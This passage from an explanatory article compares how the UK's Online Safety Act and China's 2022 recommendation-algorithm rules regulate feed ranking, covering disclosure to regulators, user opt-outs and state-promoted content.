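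The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act 2023 also treats ranking as a source of risk, but focuses on illegal content and children. Companies must assess the risks from their algorithms, and since July 2025 some have had to keep harmful content out of children's feeds. The regulator, Ofcom, can require companies to provide information about their algorithms and to demonstrate them. The Act does much less about legal content shown to adults, so a platform may be able to show them more and more angry political posts without violating it. A parliamentary committee concluded in 2025 that the Act did not adequately deal with the amplification of legal but harmful material.

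### China's official values

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, include several protections similar to those in Europe. Companies must let people turn off personalised recommendations and delete the labels the software uses to describe their interests. They may not design algorithms that encourage addiction. Services that can influence public opinion must also file details of their algorithms with the state.

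The same rules require companies to follow "mainstream" values, spread "positive energy" and display suitable material prominently, in places such as the home page and the list of popular searches. Users who switch personalisation off still see the material the state prefers, because everybody sees those places.

The regulator publishes short summaries of the algorithms that companies file. These describe in general terms what a system does but omit its weights, so they reveal less than X's published code. The state can see more than the public and can order changes without telling users. In late 2024, it began a campaign against several problems with algorithms, including feeds that trap people in "information cocoons". A company could respond by showing a wider range of subjects while still promoting the same official values.

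The written rules are good evidence of what the government intended, but they don't show how much people's feeds changed as a result. Chinese platforms already promoted official material before 2022, so its presence today is little evidence that the rules had an effect. Researchers could compare the list of popular searches with what people actually searched for, before and after the rules took effect, but they would need the companies' search records.
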